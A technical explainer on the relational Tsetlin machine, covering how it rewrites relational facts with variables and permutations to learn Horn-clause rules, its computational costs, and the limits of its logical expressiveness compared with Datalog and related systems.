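# The relational Tsetlin machine and the learning of logical rules with variables

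## The Tsetlin machine and why its authors wanted rules about relations

The relational Tsetlin machine is a machine-learning method that learns logical rules about relations between unnamed things. One such rule is that if X is a parent of Z, and Z is a parent of Y, then X is a grandparent of Y. Rupsa Saha of the University of Agder in Norway developed the method with Ole-Christoffer Granmo, Vladimir Zadorozhny and Morten Goodwin. They released a preprint, *A Relational Tsetlin Machine with Applications to Natural Language Understanding*, in February 2021 (Saha, Granmo and colleagues, 2021). The *Journal of Intelligent Information Systems* published the revised article online under the same title on 1 January 2022 (Saha, Granmo and colleagues, 2022).

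The relational Tsetlin machine extends the Tsetlin machine, which Granmo created in 2018 to classify data by a vote among simple AND-rules. Saha and colleagues call the older version the propositional Tsetlin machine because its inputs are true-or-false facts, such as "the word *office* occurs in the first sentence", with no internal structure that the learner could use. The relational version changes the inputs and leaves the learning procedure almost unchanged.

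### How the propositional machine learns

The smallest part of a Tsetlin machine is the Tsetlin automaton, which the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin devised in the early 1960s. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) explains that the automaton solves a simple gambling problem in which two actions give rewards with unknown probabilities and it must find the better one by trial and error. Its only memory is an integer between 1 and 2N. It performs the first action in states 1 to N and the second in states N+1 to 2N. A reward moves the integer one step away from the middle, and a penalty moves it one step toward the middle or, at the border, across it. The integer therefore records how firmly past feedback has favoured the current action. With N = 3, an automaton in state 4 switches action after one penalty, while one in state 6 needs three in a row.

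Each automaton in a Tsetlin machine chooses between two actions, Exclude and Include. The input is a list of features $x_1, \ldots, x_f$, each either 0 or 1. A literal is a feature or its negation, so there are $2f$ literals. A clause is an AND of some of these literals, and each clause has its own team of $2f$ automata, one per literal. If the automaton for "not $x_3$" is in an Include state, then "not $x_3$" is one of the clause's conditions. The clause is true for an input when all its included literals are true.

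Half of the clauses have positive polarity and vote for class 1, and the other half have negative polarity and vote for class 0. Only true clauses vote. With m clauses, the total is

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{m/2} C_j^+(X) - \sum_{j=1}^{m/2} C_j^-(X),$$

and the machine outputs 1 if v is at least 0, otherwise 0. Granmo's first design joined the clauses with a plain OR, which can already express any propositional formula if there are enough clauses. The vote replaced it because real data are noisy. Under OR a single mistaken clause settles the answer, whereas in a sum other clauses can outweigh it.

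A standard example is exclusive or (XOR), where the output is 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. If all four inputs are equally common, neither feature alone carries any information about the output, so a learner that weighs features one at a time cannot learn XOR. Four clauses are enough to compute it. If a bar means NOT and a product means AND, the two positive clauses are $x_1\bar{x}_2$ and $\bar{x}_1x_2$, which cover the inputs whose features differ. The two negative clauses, $x_1x_2$ and $\bar{x}_1\bar{x}_2$, cover the inputs whose features agree. For the input (1, 0), only $x_1\bar{x}_2$ is true, so v = 1 and the output is 1. For (1, 1), only $x_1x_2$ is true, so v = −1 and the output is 0.

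Finding such clauses is the hard part. Earlier attempts to combine many Tsetlin automata suffered from noise because each automaton changes its action partly at random, and in a large team these changes obscure the feedback that any one member needs. Granmo addressed this with two feedback rules, which swap roles for clauses with negative polarity. For a clause with positive polarity, they work as follows.

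Type I feedback applies to examples whose correct class is 1, and it builds up patterns that recur in that class. If the clause and the literal are both true, the literal's automaton moves toward Include with probability (s−1)/s. If either is false, it moves toward Exclude with probability 1/s. The user sets s, which is called the specificity.

Type II feedback applies to examples whose correct class is 0, and it acts only when the clause is true and has therefore voted wrongly. It penalizes Exclude for every literal that is false in the example, because including any one of them would have made the clause false.

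Suppose a positive clause in the XOR task consists of $x_1$ alone. The clause is true for the input (1, 1), whose correct class is 0, so Type II feedback pushes the automata for $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ toward Include. If the automaton for $\bar{x}_2$ switches to Include first, the clause becomes $x_1\bar{x}_2$, which is one of the two positive clauses in the solution. If the automaton for $\bar{x}_1$ switches first, the clause contains a contradiction and can never be true. Type I feedback then slowly removes its literals, after which the clause can again learn a useful pattern.

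The effect of s follows from the Type I probabilities. Let p be the share of class-1 examples receiving feedback in which a clause and one further literal are both true. The average push toward Include is p(s−1)/s and the average push toward Exclude is (1−p)/s, so the two balance at p = 1/s. With s = 4, a literal tends to enter a clause as long as the longer clause still fits more than a quarter of those examples. With s = 10, the threshold is a tenth, so clauses grow longer and pick out rarer patterns.

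The other setting is the voting target T, which spreads the clauses over different patterns. For an example of class 1, each clause receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T, where v is the vote, limited to the range from −T to T. For class 0, the sign of v flips. With T = 10, each clause has a 50% chance of feedback when the vote is 0, a 20% chance when it is 6, and no chance when it is 10 or more. Once enough clauses recognize a kind of example, examples of that kind stop changing the clauses, and the remaining clauses can learn patterns that the machine still gets wrong.

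Granmo used a game-theoretic analysis to argue that the stable states of this process match the formulas with the best possible accuracy, and reported results competitive with neural networks, decision trees and other standard methods on five datasets. *torchtsetlin* (2026) implements the propositional machine for PyTorch, a software library widely used for neural networks.

### Why names were a problem

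The relational Tsetlin machine was designed to answer questions about short texts. One example in the paper is a story of three sentences, followed by the question "Where is William?": William goes to the office, Susan goes to the garden, and then William goes to the pantry. A propositional machine can learn a clause that votes for "pantry" when the question is about William, he goes to the office in the first sentence, and he goes to the pantry in the third. That clause is readable and correct, but it is useless for a story in which Rory goes to the conservatory and then to the cinema, because every one of its literals is tied to a name or place that the new story lacks.

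More training on stories about William would not help, because the machine receives "William" and "Rory" as separate true-or-false inputs with no connection between them. No literal stands for "the person in the question, whoever that is", so the machine needs a separate clause for each combination of person and place. With 20 people and 5 places, a rule as simple as "a person who has just gone to a place is there" takes a hundred clauses, and these still fail for a twenty-first person.

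A related experiment suggested that removing the names could improve accuracy. In *Using Tsetlin Machine to discover interpretable rules in natural language processing applications*, Saha, Granmo and Goodwin (2021) trained a propositional machine on 997 conversations about the weather between a driver and a digital assistant. For each turn of a conversation, the machine classified whether location information was present. Its features were the words of the current and earlier turns, each marked with its turn number. When the researchers replaced every place name with the single token LOC, accuracy rose from 91.49% to 95.8%. For the question "In the next 48 h will it rain in Alhambra?", one of the active clauses required only LOC and "in" in the first turn. The article came out after the relational preprint, but in it the three researchers say they meant to exploit this gain in the relational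 machine.

This is modest evidence. The task was to detect whether a turn contains location information, and replacing each place name with LOC already does a good part of the detecting. A support vector machine, an older standard classifier, reached 94.9% with the original place names, but the article gives no figure for it with the token, so it is unclear whether the Tsetlin machine gains more than other methods would. A single token also removes the distinction between places. Detecting a mention of a place doesn't require that distinction, but answering "Where is William?" requires telling the office from the pantry. The relational machine therefore needs several placeholders and a way to track what each one stands for.

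Researchers in inductive logic programming had already worked for decades on learning rules with variables from positive and negative examples and background knowledge. Saha and colleagues conclude that neither this approach nor the others they review can be applied efficiently and systematically to question answering, especially when the data are noisy and uncertain. They base this conclusion on the literature and did not test any inductive logic programming system themselves. Their theoretical motive is that logic with variables has more computational power than propositional logic.

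Granmo makes a broader case for logic in the abstract of a talk, *The Tsetlin Machine - From Arithmetic- to Logic-based AI*, arguing that machine-learning models built on correlation are brittle. They do not separate correlation from causation, so they give limited insight and cannot reason about the effects of actions. Tsetlin machines instead produce "propositional/relational Horn clauses (logical rules)" and express uncertainty through the number of clauses that agree. Granmo calls the result logically interpretable learning, meaning that people can easily follow both the finished model and how it learned.

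The part about causation does not follow from the machine as it stands. Type I feedback strengthens literals that tend to be true together in examples of a class, and Type II feedback adds literals that separate those examples from the other class. Neither distinguishes a cause from something that merely accompanies it. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) describes the machine as learning "correlations between features and labels". Granmo's abstract presents causal Horn clauses as a prospect for future research, along with recursive ones, whose conclusions can feed back into their own conditions.

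The claim about readability is better supported, at least for single clauses, but a whole model can be too large to read. Saha, Granmo and Goodwin used 40 clauses for the weather conversations but 4,000 to classify tweets as positive or negative. To describe what a machine had learned overall, they searched for combinations of literals that recurred in its clauses, in one case over more than 300 training runs. Rules with variables could address the problem more directly, since one of them can replace a whole family of rules about particular names.

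Granmo also has a commercial interest in the argument. According to Literal Labs' *Professor Ole-Christoffer Granmo*, he chairs the company's Technical Steering Committee. The company sells models trained with Tsetlin machines, advertises them as 54 times faster than neural networks, and repeats the relational paper's main results in its promotional material.

### The logic that the relational version uses

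A constant, such as Mary, names a particular thing, while a variable, such as X or $Z_1$, can stand for anything. A relation applied to constants or variables is called an atom. For example, parent(Bob, Mary) is the atom for "Bob is a parent of Mary". An atom without variables is called ground, and it is either true or false, like a feature of the propositional machine.

A Horn clause is a rule with one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. By custom the conclusion comes first:

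grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).

Here Z is a free variable because it appears in the conditions but not in the conclusion. The rule applies if at least one person can take the place of Z. The strict definition does not allow negated conditions, but Saha and colleagues drop this restriction.

The two meanings of "clause" fit together fairly well. The AND that a Tsetlin machine learns gives the conditions of a Horn clause, and the class it votes for gives the conclusion. But in logic, a conclusion follows once its conditions hold, whereas a Tsetlin clause only adds a vote, and other clauses can outvote it.

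A set of Horn clauses forms a logic program. To define what a program means, Saha and colleagues use two standard notions named after the logician Jacques Herbrand, and they illustrate them with a program of three lines:

p(a).
q(c).
q(X) ← p(X).

The first two lines are facts, which hold without conditions. The third is a rule that whatever has property p also has property q. The Herbrand base is the set of all ground atoms that the program's relations and constants can form, whether true or not. With the relations p and q and the constants a and c, its members are p(a), p(c), q(a) and q(c).

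The least Herbrand model is the set of atoms that follow from the program. It is built by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding every conclusion whose conditions are already in the set. The first round adds the two facts, p(a) and q(c). The second adds q(a), because the rule applies with a in place of X. The third adds nothing, so the process stops at {p(a), q(a), q(c)}. The atom p(c) is left out and counts as false, because it is not a fact and no rule produces it. All four atoms together would also satisfy every line of the program. The model is called "least" because it leaves out atoms, such as p(c), that don't follow from the program.

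Saha and colleagues define the learning problem as the reverse of this computation. The learner receives some of the atoms in a least Herbrand model and the atoms that the rules derive from them. Both sets are noisy, with a few atoms randomly removed and a few false ones added. The learner has to recover the rules from many such observations.

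## How the machine learns rules with variables

Let X be the atoms that a learner receives and Y the atoms that the unknown rules derive from them. In a family, X could list who is a parent of whom, and Y who is a grandparent of whom. The task is to predict Y from X, although both sets are noisy. Saha and colleagues' algorithm rewrites each observed pair of X and Y as a list of true-or-false inputs with a true-or-false target, one target atom at a time. It then trains an existing version of the Tsetlin machine designed for images.

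### From atoms to inputs

The rewriting first gives every ground atom its own input. With q constants, a relation with w places has $q^w$ ground atoms. For a family of four (Bob, Mary, Jane and Peter), the relation "parent" therefore has $4^2 = 16$ inputs, from parent(Bob, Bob) to parent(Peter, Peter). An input is 1 if its atom is among the observed facts, and 0 otherwise. If the facts are that Bob is a parent of Mary and of Jane, and that Mary is a parent of Peter, three inputs are 1 and thirteen are 0.

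A propositional Tsetlin machine can learn from these inputs directly, but its clauses would mention Bob and Mary by name. They would be useless for another family, just as the clause about William is useless for a story about Rory. The following steps remove the names.

### Replacing names with variables

The algorithm first replaces the constants in the target with $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and so on, from left to right, and then makes the same replacements in the input. In an example from Saha and colleagues, the input is parent(Bob, Mary) and the target is child(Mary, Bob), with the value 1. Mary comes first in the target, so Mary becomes $Z_1$ and Bob becomes $Z_2$. The input is now parent($Z_2$, $Z_1$) and the target is child($Z_1$, $Z_2$).

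If the next example is about Mary and Ann, the same two atoms come out. After enough examples the machine learns

child($Z_1$, $Z_2$) ← parent($Z_2$, $Z_1$),

because that input predicts the target perfectly, while others, such as parent($Z_1$, $Z_1$), do not. Inside the Tsetlin machine, parent($Z_2$, $Z_1$) is still a single true-or-false feature, and the variables are just part of its label. All the relational structure comes from the way the algorithm prepares the inputs.

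In a second example, the input is again parent(Bob, Mary), but the target is child(Jane, Bob), with the value 0. Now Jane is $Z_1$ and Bob is $Z_2$. Mary does not occur in the target, so she gets the free variable $Z_3$, and the input becomes parent($Z_2$, $Z_3$). The learned clause requires parent($Z_2$, $Z_1$). That atom is missing from the input, so its value is 0 and the clause is correctly false.

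This step relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact the input does not state as false. Without this assumption, the input would not rule out that Bob is Jane's parent. The assumption is reasonable for short stories that state everything relevant, but riskier for ordinary documents, where the writer may have left out a true fact.

### The grandparent example

With only one person left over, there was no choice to make about the free variable. The grandparent rule is harder. The facts are the three about Bob's family, and the target is grandparent(Bob, Peter), with the value 1. Bob becomes $Z_1$ and Peter becomes $Z_2$, which turns the input into

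parent($Z_1$, Mary), parent(Mary, $Z_2$), parent($Z_1$, Jane).

Mary and Jane still need variables, and nothing determines which of them should be $Z_3$ and which $Z_4$. With four variables there are again 16 parent features, though these 16 now serve any family of four. Their values depend on the choice:

| Feature | $Z_3$ = Mary, $Z_4$ = Jane | $Z_3$ = Jane, $Z_4$ = Mary |
|---|---|---|
| parent($Z_1$, $Z_3$) | 1 | 1 |
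| parent($Z_1$, $Z_4$) | 1 | 1 |
| parent($Z_3$, $Z_2$) | 1 | 0 |
| parent($Z_4$, $Z_2$) | 0 | 1 |
| the other 12 | 0 | 0 |

The machine should learn the clause parent($Z_1$, $Z_3$) AND parent($Z_3$, $Z_2$). It is true in the first column, where Mary links Bob and Peter, but false in the second, because Jane is not Peter's parent.

If the algorithm picked one column arbitrarily for each example, the person in the middle would be $Z_3$ in some examples and $Z_4$ in others. The machine would then need two clauses that differ only in a variable's number. To avoid such duplicates, the algorithm generates all permutations of the free variables and counts a clause as true if it is true under at least one of them. *A Logic-Based Explainable Framework for Relation Classification of Human Rights Violations*, by Bhattarai, Saha and colleagues, uses the same procedure for the same reason. The permutations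 make either of the two clauses sufficient by itself, but the machine can still learn both.

The test must also fail when the target relation does not hold. In the same family, the target grandparent(Bob, Jane) has the value 0. Here $Z_1$ is Bob, $Z_2$ is Jane, and $Z_3$ can be Mary or Peter. Bob is a parent of Mary, but Mary is not a parent of Jane. Bob is not a parent of Peter. The clause is therefore false under both assignments and casts no vote.

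### Why a test for images can express "there exists"

The method of trying every assignment and accepting a single success comes from image recognition. In *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues (2019) moved a small window across an image and tested each clause on every patch it covered. Granmo (2023) gives an example in *Convolution*, a chapter of his textbook on Tsetlin machines. A circle can appear in four positions in an image of 4 × 4 pixels. A machine that processes the whole image at once needs four rules for the circle, one per position, but a machine with a window of 3 × 3 pixels needs only one. In his example image, that rule is true on the third of the four patches and false on the others, so it is true for the image.

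In symbols, if $C^b$ is the value of a clause on patch b and there are B patches, the value for the image is

$$C = C^1 \lor C^2 \lor \cdots \lor C^B,$$

where ∨ means OR. The relational machine puts an assignment of the free variables in the place of each patch. For Bob and Peter, the grandparent clause is true if

(parent(Bob, Mary) ∧ parent(Mary, Peter)) ∨ (parent(Bob, Jane) ∧ parent(Jane, Peter)),

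where ∧ means AND. With Mary and Jane as the only candidates, this is exactly the condition that there exists a $Z_3$ such that Bob is a parent of $Z_3$ and $Z_3$ is a parent of Peter. "There exists" over a finite list of candidates is an OR with one part for each candidate, so the image test carries over without any change.

The algorithm gives each constant its own variable, so $Z_3$ never stands for the same person as $Z_1$ or $Z_2$, as it could in ordinary logic. This small difference doesn't matter for parents, since nobody is their own parent. But suppose the rule were that $Z_1$ will follow the advice of $Z_2$ if $Z_1$ trusts some $Z_3$ who trusts $Z_2$. In logic, a person who trusts both themselves and $Z_2$ satisfies that rule directly. The relational machine would need a separate clause with the conditions trusts($Z_1$, $Z_1$) and trusts($Z_1$, $Z_2$).

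The variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ replace every pair of people in a target, so a clause learned from some pairs applies to any other pair without a special test for "for all".

Saha and colleagues also write the grandparent rule as a formula with both quantifiers, ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there exists", but the printed version lacks a closing bracket:

∀$Z_1$, $Z_2$(∃$Z_3$(parent($Z_1$, $Z_3$) ∧ parent($Z_3$, $Z_2$) → grandparent($Z_1$, $Z_2$))

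As written, ∃$Z_3$ covers the whole implication, so the formula means that for any two people there is some third person for whom the implication holds. This is much weaker than the intended rule, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false. For example, Jane is not Peter's parent, so the condition is false with Jane as $Z_3$. The formula therefore holds for Bob and Peter whether or not Bob is Peter's grandparent.

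The missing bracket belongs before the arrow:

∀$Z_1$, $Z_2$(∃$Z_3$(parent($Z_1$, $Z_3$) ∧ parent($Z_3$, $Z_2$)) → grandparent($Z_1$, $Z_2$))

Now ∃$Z_3$ covers only the conditions, so $Z_1$ is a grandparent of $Z_2$ if at least one person $Z_3$ satisfies them. The error is only in the notation, because the algorithm computes this version. It applies OR to the clause's conditions before the clause votes for the conclusion.

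### Feedback when several assignments match

Type I and Type II feedback both depend on which literals are true, and the table shows that a literal can be true under one assignment and false under another. The relational machine takes its solution from the convolutional machine, which picks one patch at random from those on which the clause is true and gives the usual feedback for that patch alone. If the clause is true on no patch, Type II feedback does not apply, and Type I feedback reduces to its weak push toward Exclude, which doesn't depend on the patch. Granmo and colleagues chose the patch at random so that different clauses would learn different patterns within an image.

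Suppose a positive clause consists of parent($Z_1$, $Z_3$) alone and receives Type I feedback for Bob and Peter. Both assignments match, since Mary and Jane are both Bob's children. If the draw selects the assignment with Mary as $Z_3$, the literal parent($Z_3$, $Z_2$) is true, and its automaton moves toward Include with probability (s−1)/s. If the draw selects Jane, the literal is false, and the automaton moves toward Exclude with probability 1/s. With s = 4, the average movement is

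$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

of a step toward Include. Once the literal is in the clause, only the assignment with Mary matches, and every later draw for this family reinforces the correct rule.

The same feedback can add a condition that the rule doesn't need. When $Z_3$ is Mary, parent($Z_1$, $Z_4$) is also true because Bob has another child. The automaton for that condition therefore moves toward Include too. A clause with this extra condition recognizes only grandparents who have at least two children. At s = 4, the threshold of 1/s is a quarter, so the condition tends to stay if the longer clause fits more than a quarter of the positive examples. Other clauses then have to cover the remaining families. The machine can therefore answer correctly without containing the grandparent rule in its shortest form.

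Type II feedback narrows clauses that are too broad. For the target grandparent(Bob, Jane), the clause parent($Z_1$, $Z_3$) is wrongly true with Mary as $Z_3$. The feedback pushes every literal that is false under this assignment, such as parent($Z_3$, $Z_2$), toward Include. Correcting a clause can take longer in the relational machine than in the propositional one, because a wrong clause may be true under several assignments and each round of feedback uses only one of them. The clause stays true until it fails under all assignments.

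### What the variables cost

Replacing names keeps the number of features independent of the vocabulary. Saha and colleagues count them for texts with r statements, each relating e entities. If every statement introduces a new person and a new place, the text contains r of each, so there are at most $r^e$ ways to fill the places of a relation. The features also record which statement an atom comes from, and this brings the total to

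$$o = r^{e+1}.$$

For three statements of the kind "a person moved to a place", the number of features o is $3^3 = 27$, however many names there are. If the features kept the names, o would be the number of people times places times statements, or 15,000 for 100 people and 50 places. Without the names, o still grows with the length of the text, and a story of 20 statements needs 8,000 features.

The formula assumes that each place in a relation takes a different kind of entity. In the parent relation, people fill both places, so three statements can mention six people, which gives 36 features even without the statement numbers. The paper's more general bound, which covers this case, is proportional to $z^w$, where z is the largest number of different constants in any one observation and w is the largest number of places in a relation.

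Permutations are the expensive part. For d training examples, m clauses and v free variables, the worst-case cost is

$$f(d) = d\,[\gamma(2o+1)m + v!\,\alpha\,2om + \beta(m-1)].$$

Here γ is the computation needed to update one automaton, α to AND two bits, and β to add two integers. The three terms cover updating the automata, evaluating the clauses and counting the votes. Only the evaluation term contains the factor v!, the number of ways to order v things, because feedback uses a single assignment. The factor is 2 for two free variables, 720 for six and 3,628,800 for ten.

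Images do not have this problem. The 10 × 10 pixel window that Granmo and colleagues used for handwritten digits has 361 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, whereas seven free variables already have 5,040 permutations.

Much of this work is repeated. If a clause mentions only one of ten free variables, there are only ten different cases to check, but each appears in 362,880 permutations. The published algorithm still generates every permutation, although it can leave out those that violate the relations, such as one that puts a place where a person belongs. The formula does not account for these omissions.

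In their experiments with stories, Saha and colleagues found that convolution needed "up to 1.5 times less clauses", or about two thirds as many at best. They do not give the clause counts behind this figure. They add that convolution makes sense only when the saving from fewer clauses balances the cost of the permutations, and their formula shows how quickly that becomes difficult. Leaving out the small term for counting votes, two thirds of the clauses make training cheaper only if

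$$\gamma > (2\,v! - 3)\,\alpha.$$

With two free variables, the saved updates outweigh the extra clause evaluation only if updating an automaton takes more work than an AND of two bits, which is plausible. With three variables, an update has to take more than 9 times as much work as the AND, and with six, more than 1,437 times as much. After training, there are no updates to save, and even with two free variables, evaluating two thirds of the clauses twice takes a third more work than evaluating all of them once.

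The saving could be larger for rules like the grandparent rule. Without permutations, the person in the middle could have any of the v free variables, so the machine would need v versions of the same clause. Convolution needs only one version but evaluates it on v! permutations. The two approaches therefore require the same amount of evaluation at v = 2, and convolution requires more from v = 3 onward.

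The permutations also give the machine arrangements of the variables that happen to be missing from the training data, which helps when there are few examples. A later design, described in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2025), keeps the "at least one match" test without the permutations. It represents the input as a graph and counts a clause as true if the clause matches at least one node, so the number of checks grows with the number of nodes.

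## What the rules can and cannot express

### What the variables add

The grandparent rule has three variables. In a group of 100 people, each variable can stand for any of 100 names, so a learner without variables would need up to 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 ground rules to cover the same cases, or 970,200 if the three people must differ. The grandparent rule also works for anyone who joins the group later, while a learner without variables would need about 30,000 more ground rules for the 101st person.

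For a fixed group, though, propositional logic can express everything the rule does, because "there exists" amounts to an OR over the candidates. A propositional Tsetlin machine could in principle represent that OR with one clause per candidate. Saha and colleagues assume a finite set of constants and exclude recursion, so the same rewriting works for every program their machine can learn. Within a fixed group, variables make rules shorter and easier to learn, but they do not let the machine define any relation that a propositional machine could not.

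Rules with variables can express more than propositional formulas when the group can grow. A single rule defines "grandparent" in families of every size, while a propositional formula has to list the candidates. The trained machine has this advantage only in part, because its number of variables is the largest number of constants in any one observation. A machine set up for families of four has no inputs for a fifth person, although someone who reads the rule can still apply it to a larger family.

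### Ancestors at any distance

"Ancestor" takes two rules:

ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).

The second rule is recursive because the relation in its conclusion also appears in its conditions, so each application reaches one generation further. The relational Tsetlin machine does not learn such rules. It needs a separate clause for parents, another for grandparents, and so on, so any set of clauses it learns covers lines of descent only up to a certain length. Three clauses are enough for a family of four, where no line has more than three steps. A line of ten steps has nine people in the middle, each needing a free variable, and nine free variables have 362,880 permutations.

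Full first-order logic would not solve this problem either, because it cannot define the transitive closure of a relation, the general form of "ancestor". Kowalski (2014), in *History of Logic Programming*, recalls that David Harel made this criticism in a harsh 1980 review of the proceedings of a database workshop, whose contributors had claimed to define relations in first-order logic. As ordinary first-order statements, the two rules require every real ancestor to count as an ancestor, but they also allow extra pairs. The least Herbrand model removes the extra pairs, but choosing the smallest model goes beyond first-order logic.

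### The comparison with a universal Turing machine

Saha and colleagues write that first-order logic is required to match the computing power of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. They present the relational Tsetlin machine as a first step toward that power and plan to reach it by adding recursive Horn clauses.

Recursion alone is not enough. According to Kowalski, Horn clauses have the power of Turing machines if they may contain function symbols, which build new terms out of old ones. If s(X) means "the number after X", the single constant 0 yields s(0), s(s(0)) and so on without end. Two lines then define addition for all whole numbers:

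plus(0, X, X).
plus(s(X), Y, s(Z)) ← plus(X, Y, Z).

The second line reduces 2 + 1 to 1 + 1 and then to 0 + 1, where the first line applies. Function symbols can also build lists of any length, which gives a program the unlimited storage that a Turing machine needs. The logician Raymond Smullyan published an equivalent result in 1956, about two decades before researchers in logic programming proved it again.

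Horn clauses without function symbols form a language called Datalog, which allows recursion but cannot create new terms. With 100 people, there are only 10,000 possible ancestor atoms, so the computation must stop after at most 10,000 rounds that add new atoms. Every Datalog program stops for the same reason. A Turing machine can run forever, and no general procedure can determine in advance whether it will, so Datalog cannot be equivalent to a Turing machine. *Complexity and expressive power of logic programming* (Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, 2001), a standard survey, treats Datalog as one of the decidable forms of logic programming, those for which some procedure always finds the answer in finite time.

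Adding recursion would still be useful. According to Krötzsch (2015), in *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages*, the time needed to answer a Datalog query grows at most polynomially with the amount of data if the program is fixed, but can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Rondogiannis (2019) cites a classical result that if the constants in a database come in a known order, Datalog can express every query that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Such queries include finding a person's ancestors and checking whether any route connects two cities.

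Saha and colleagues base the relational Tsetlin machine on programs without function symbols and with a finite Herbrand model. Their algorithm gives every possible atom its own input. Function symbols would require infinitely many inputs, because they would make the number of possible atoms infinite, so the group would have to change the foundation of its method to allow them.

### Can Horn clauses describe any formula?

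Saha and colleagues also describe Horn clauses as "powerful enough to describe any logical formula", citing Kowalski. A simple counterexample is "A or B", as in "Mary is in the office or Mary is in the garden".

No set of Horn clauses can mean exactly "A or B", where A means that Mary is in one place and B that she is in another. Such a set would have to be true when only A is true and also when only B is true. But if Horn clauses are true in two situations, they are also true in the situation that contains only the facts common to both. If a rule's conditions are among the common facts, they hold in both situations, so its conclusion holds in both and is itself a common fact. Here the two situations have no facts in common, so the clauses would also have to be true when Mary is in neither place, which "A or B" rules out.

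The rules cannot express a choice between conclusions, but they can express alternatives among conditions. For example, the rules C ← A and C ← B together make C true if either A or B is true.

This limit matters for the relational machine because the machine relies on the closed-world assumption. In an example Kowalski takes from the logician Ray Reiter, a database contains only "p or q". Neither p nor q follows from it, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the database. A story in which Mary went "to the office or the garden" would cause the same problem, because the machine has an input for each place but none for the uncertainty between them.

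Strict Horn clauses cannot express exclusive or, the example that the propositional machine solves with four clauses. Without negated conditions, an additional fact cannot cancel a conclusion. If the output is 1 when only $x_1$ is true, it must stay 1 when $x_2$ becomes true as well.

Kowalski's chapter supports the claim that Horn clauses with function symbols can compute anything that a computer can. This does not mean that every logical statement is equivalent to a set of Horn clauses. Kowalski considers Horn clauses sufficient in theory for programming and databases but "not adequate for artificial intelligence", mainly because they provide no way to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives.

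### Rules with negation

Saha and colleagues use a broader definition, which allows a negation on any atom in a rule, even the conclusion. Rules with negated conditions form what Kowalski calls normal logic programs, and they can express exclusive or. A least Herbrand model contains only atoms without negation, so it cannot include a negated conclusion. The machine's nearest counterpart to such a conclusion is a clause with negative polarity, which votes against the target.

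Negation makes the order of computation important. Take this program:

r.
q ← r.
p ← not q.

Suppose "not q" counts as true as long as q is missing. The first round then adds both r and p. The second round adds q, which removes the reason for p, but p is already in the set. Finishing the computation of q before using the rule for p solves this, leaving r and q true and p false. Without recursion, such an order always exists, because one can arrange the relations so that each depends only on earlier ones. The machine's rules therefore have a definite meaning, although they are not strictly Horn clauses.

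With recursion, there may be no such order. For example, the rules p ← not q and q ← not p fit equally well whether only p is true or only q is true. If the group adds recursion as planned, it will have to restrict negation or choose among several definitions of what a program means.

The machine counts a clause with free variables as true if a single assignment satisfies it, so the rule childless($Z_1$) ← not parent($Z_1$, $Z_2$) does not define having no children. Bob has two daughters, but the clause is true for him when $Z_2$ is Peter, who is not his child. To exclude children, a clause needs one negated condition for each of the other people. A simpler solution is a clause with negative polarity that consists of parent($Z_1$, $Z_2$) and votes against "childless" if $Z_1$ has a child.

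### Earlier ways of turning relations into features

Propositionalization is an old technique that turns relations into true-or-false features so that an ordinary learner can use them. *Propositionalization and Embeddings* (Lavrač, Škrlj and Robnik-Šikonja, 2020) names LINUS, a system from 1991, as one of its pioneers. LINUS did not allow recursion or variables that appear only in a rule's conditions, and it could not join several conditions in one query. It therefore could not express the grandparent rule. Of these restrictions, the relational Tsetlin machine shares only the one on recursion.

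Later systems also overcame the other restrictions, usually by building compound features before learning starts. Lavrač and colleagues illustrate the need for such features with toy trains. If one feature records that a train has a short car and another that it has a car with a peaked roof, the two don't show whether it is the same car. A system such as RSD therefore constructs "has a short car with a peaked roof" as a separate feature. The relational Tsetlin machine keeps the atoms separate and tests each clause as a whole under one assignment, so a variable stands for the same car throughout. The machine can then assemble the compound condition from feedback during training, and nobody has to list the combinations in advance.

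França and colleagues had already used atoms with variables as inputs in 2014, through a method called bottom-clause propositionalization, as described in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022). The 2014 system, CILP++, trained a three-layer neural network on these features, and the trained network does not translate directly into rules. The relational Tsetlin machine adds a learner whose clauses people can read as rules and whose voting tolerates noise.

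Gao and colleagues' own system, DFOL, is even closer to the relational Tsetlin machine. It also tries different assignments and produces readable rules, although it learns them with a neural network. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat an assignment that fails. For Bob and Peter, DFOL makes one training example with Mary in the middle and another with Jane, labels both as positive, and relies on the network to tolerate the misleading second example. The Tsetlin machine keeps the assignments together and needs only one of them to satisfy the clause.

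DFOL tries far fewer assignments than the Tsetlin algorithm because the user fixes the number of variables per rule. With one free variable and ten candidates, DFOL tries ten assignments for each pair of people in the target, while the Tsetlin algorithm goes through millions of permutations. DFOL can also use the target relation with other variables as a condition, which allows recursive rules such as the one for "ancestor". Saha and colleagues do not compare their machine with LINUS or its successors, and DFOL appeared after their article.

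### The Graph Tsetlin Machine

Granmo's group later took a different approach to relational data with the Graph Tsetlin Machine, which checks nodes instead of permutations. The group published the paper in July 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Saha is one of its fifteen authors, but the paper does not cite the relational machine.

As Granmo and colleagues describe it, the input is a graph whose nodes have properties and whose edges have types. Each clause has one part per layer. The part in layer 0 tests a node's own properties. If that part is true, the node sends its neighbours a message marked with the clause and the type of edge the message travels along. The part in layer 1 tests which messages the node has received, and further layers repeat the process. A clause matches a node if all its parts are true there.

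In a small demonstration, the machine had to find three consecutive As in sequences of five letters, where each letter was a node. A clause can detect this pattern by requiring an A at one node and messages from As on both sides. With two layers and four clauses, the machine reached 100% accuracy on the test data.

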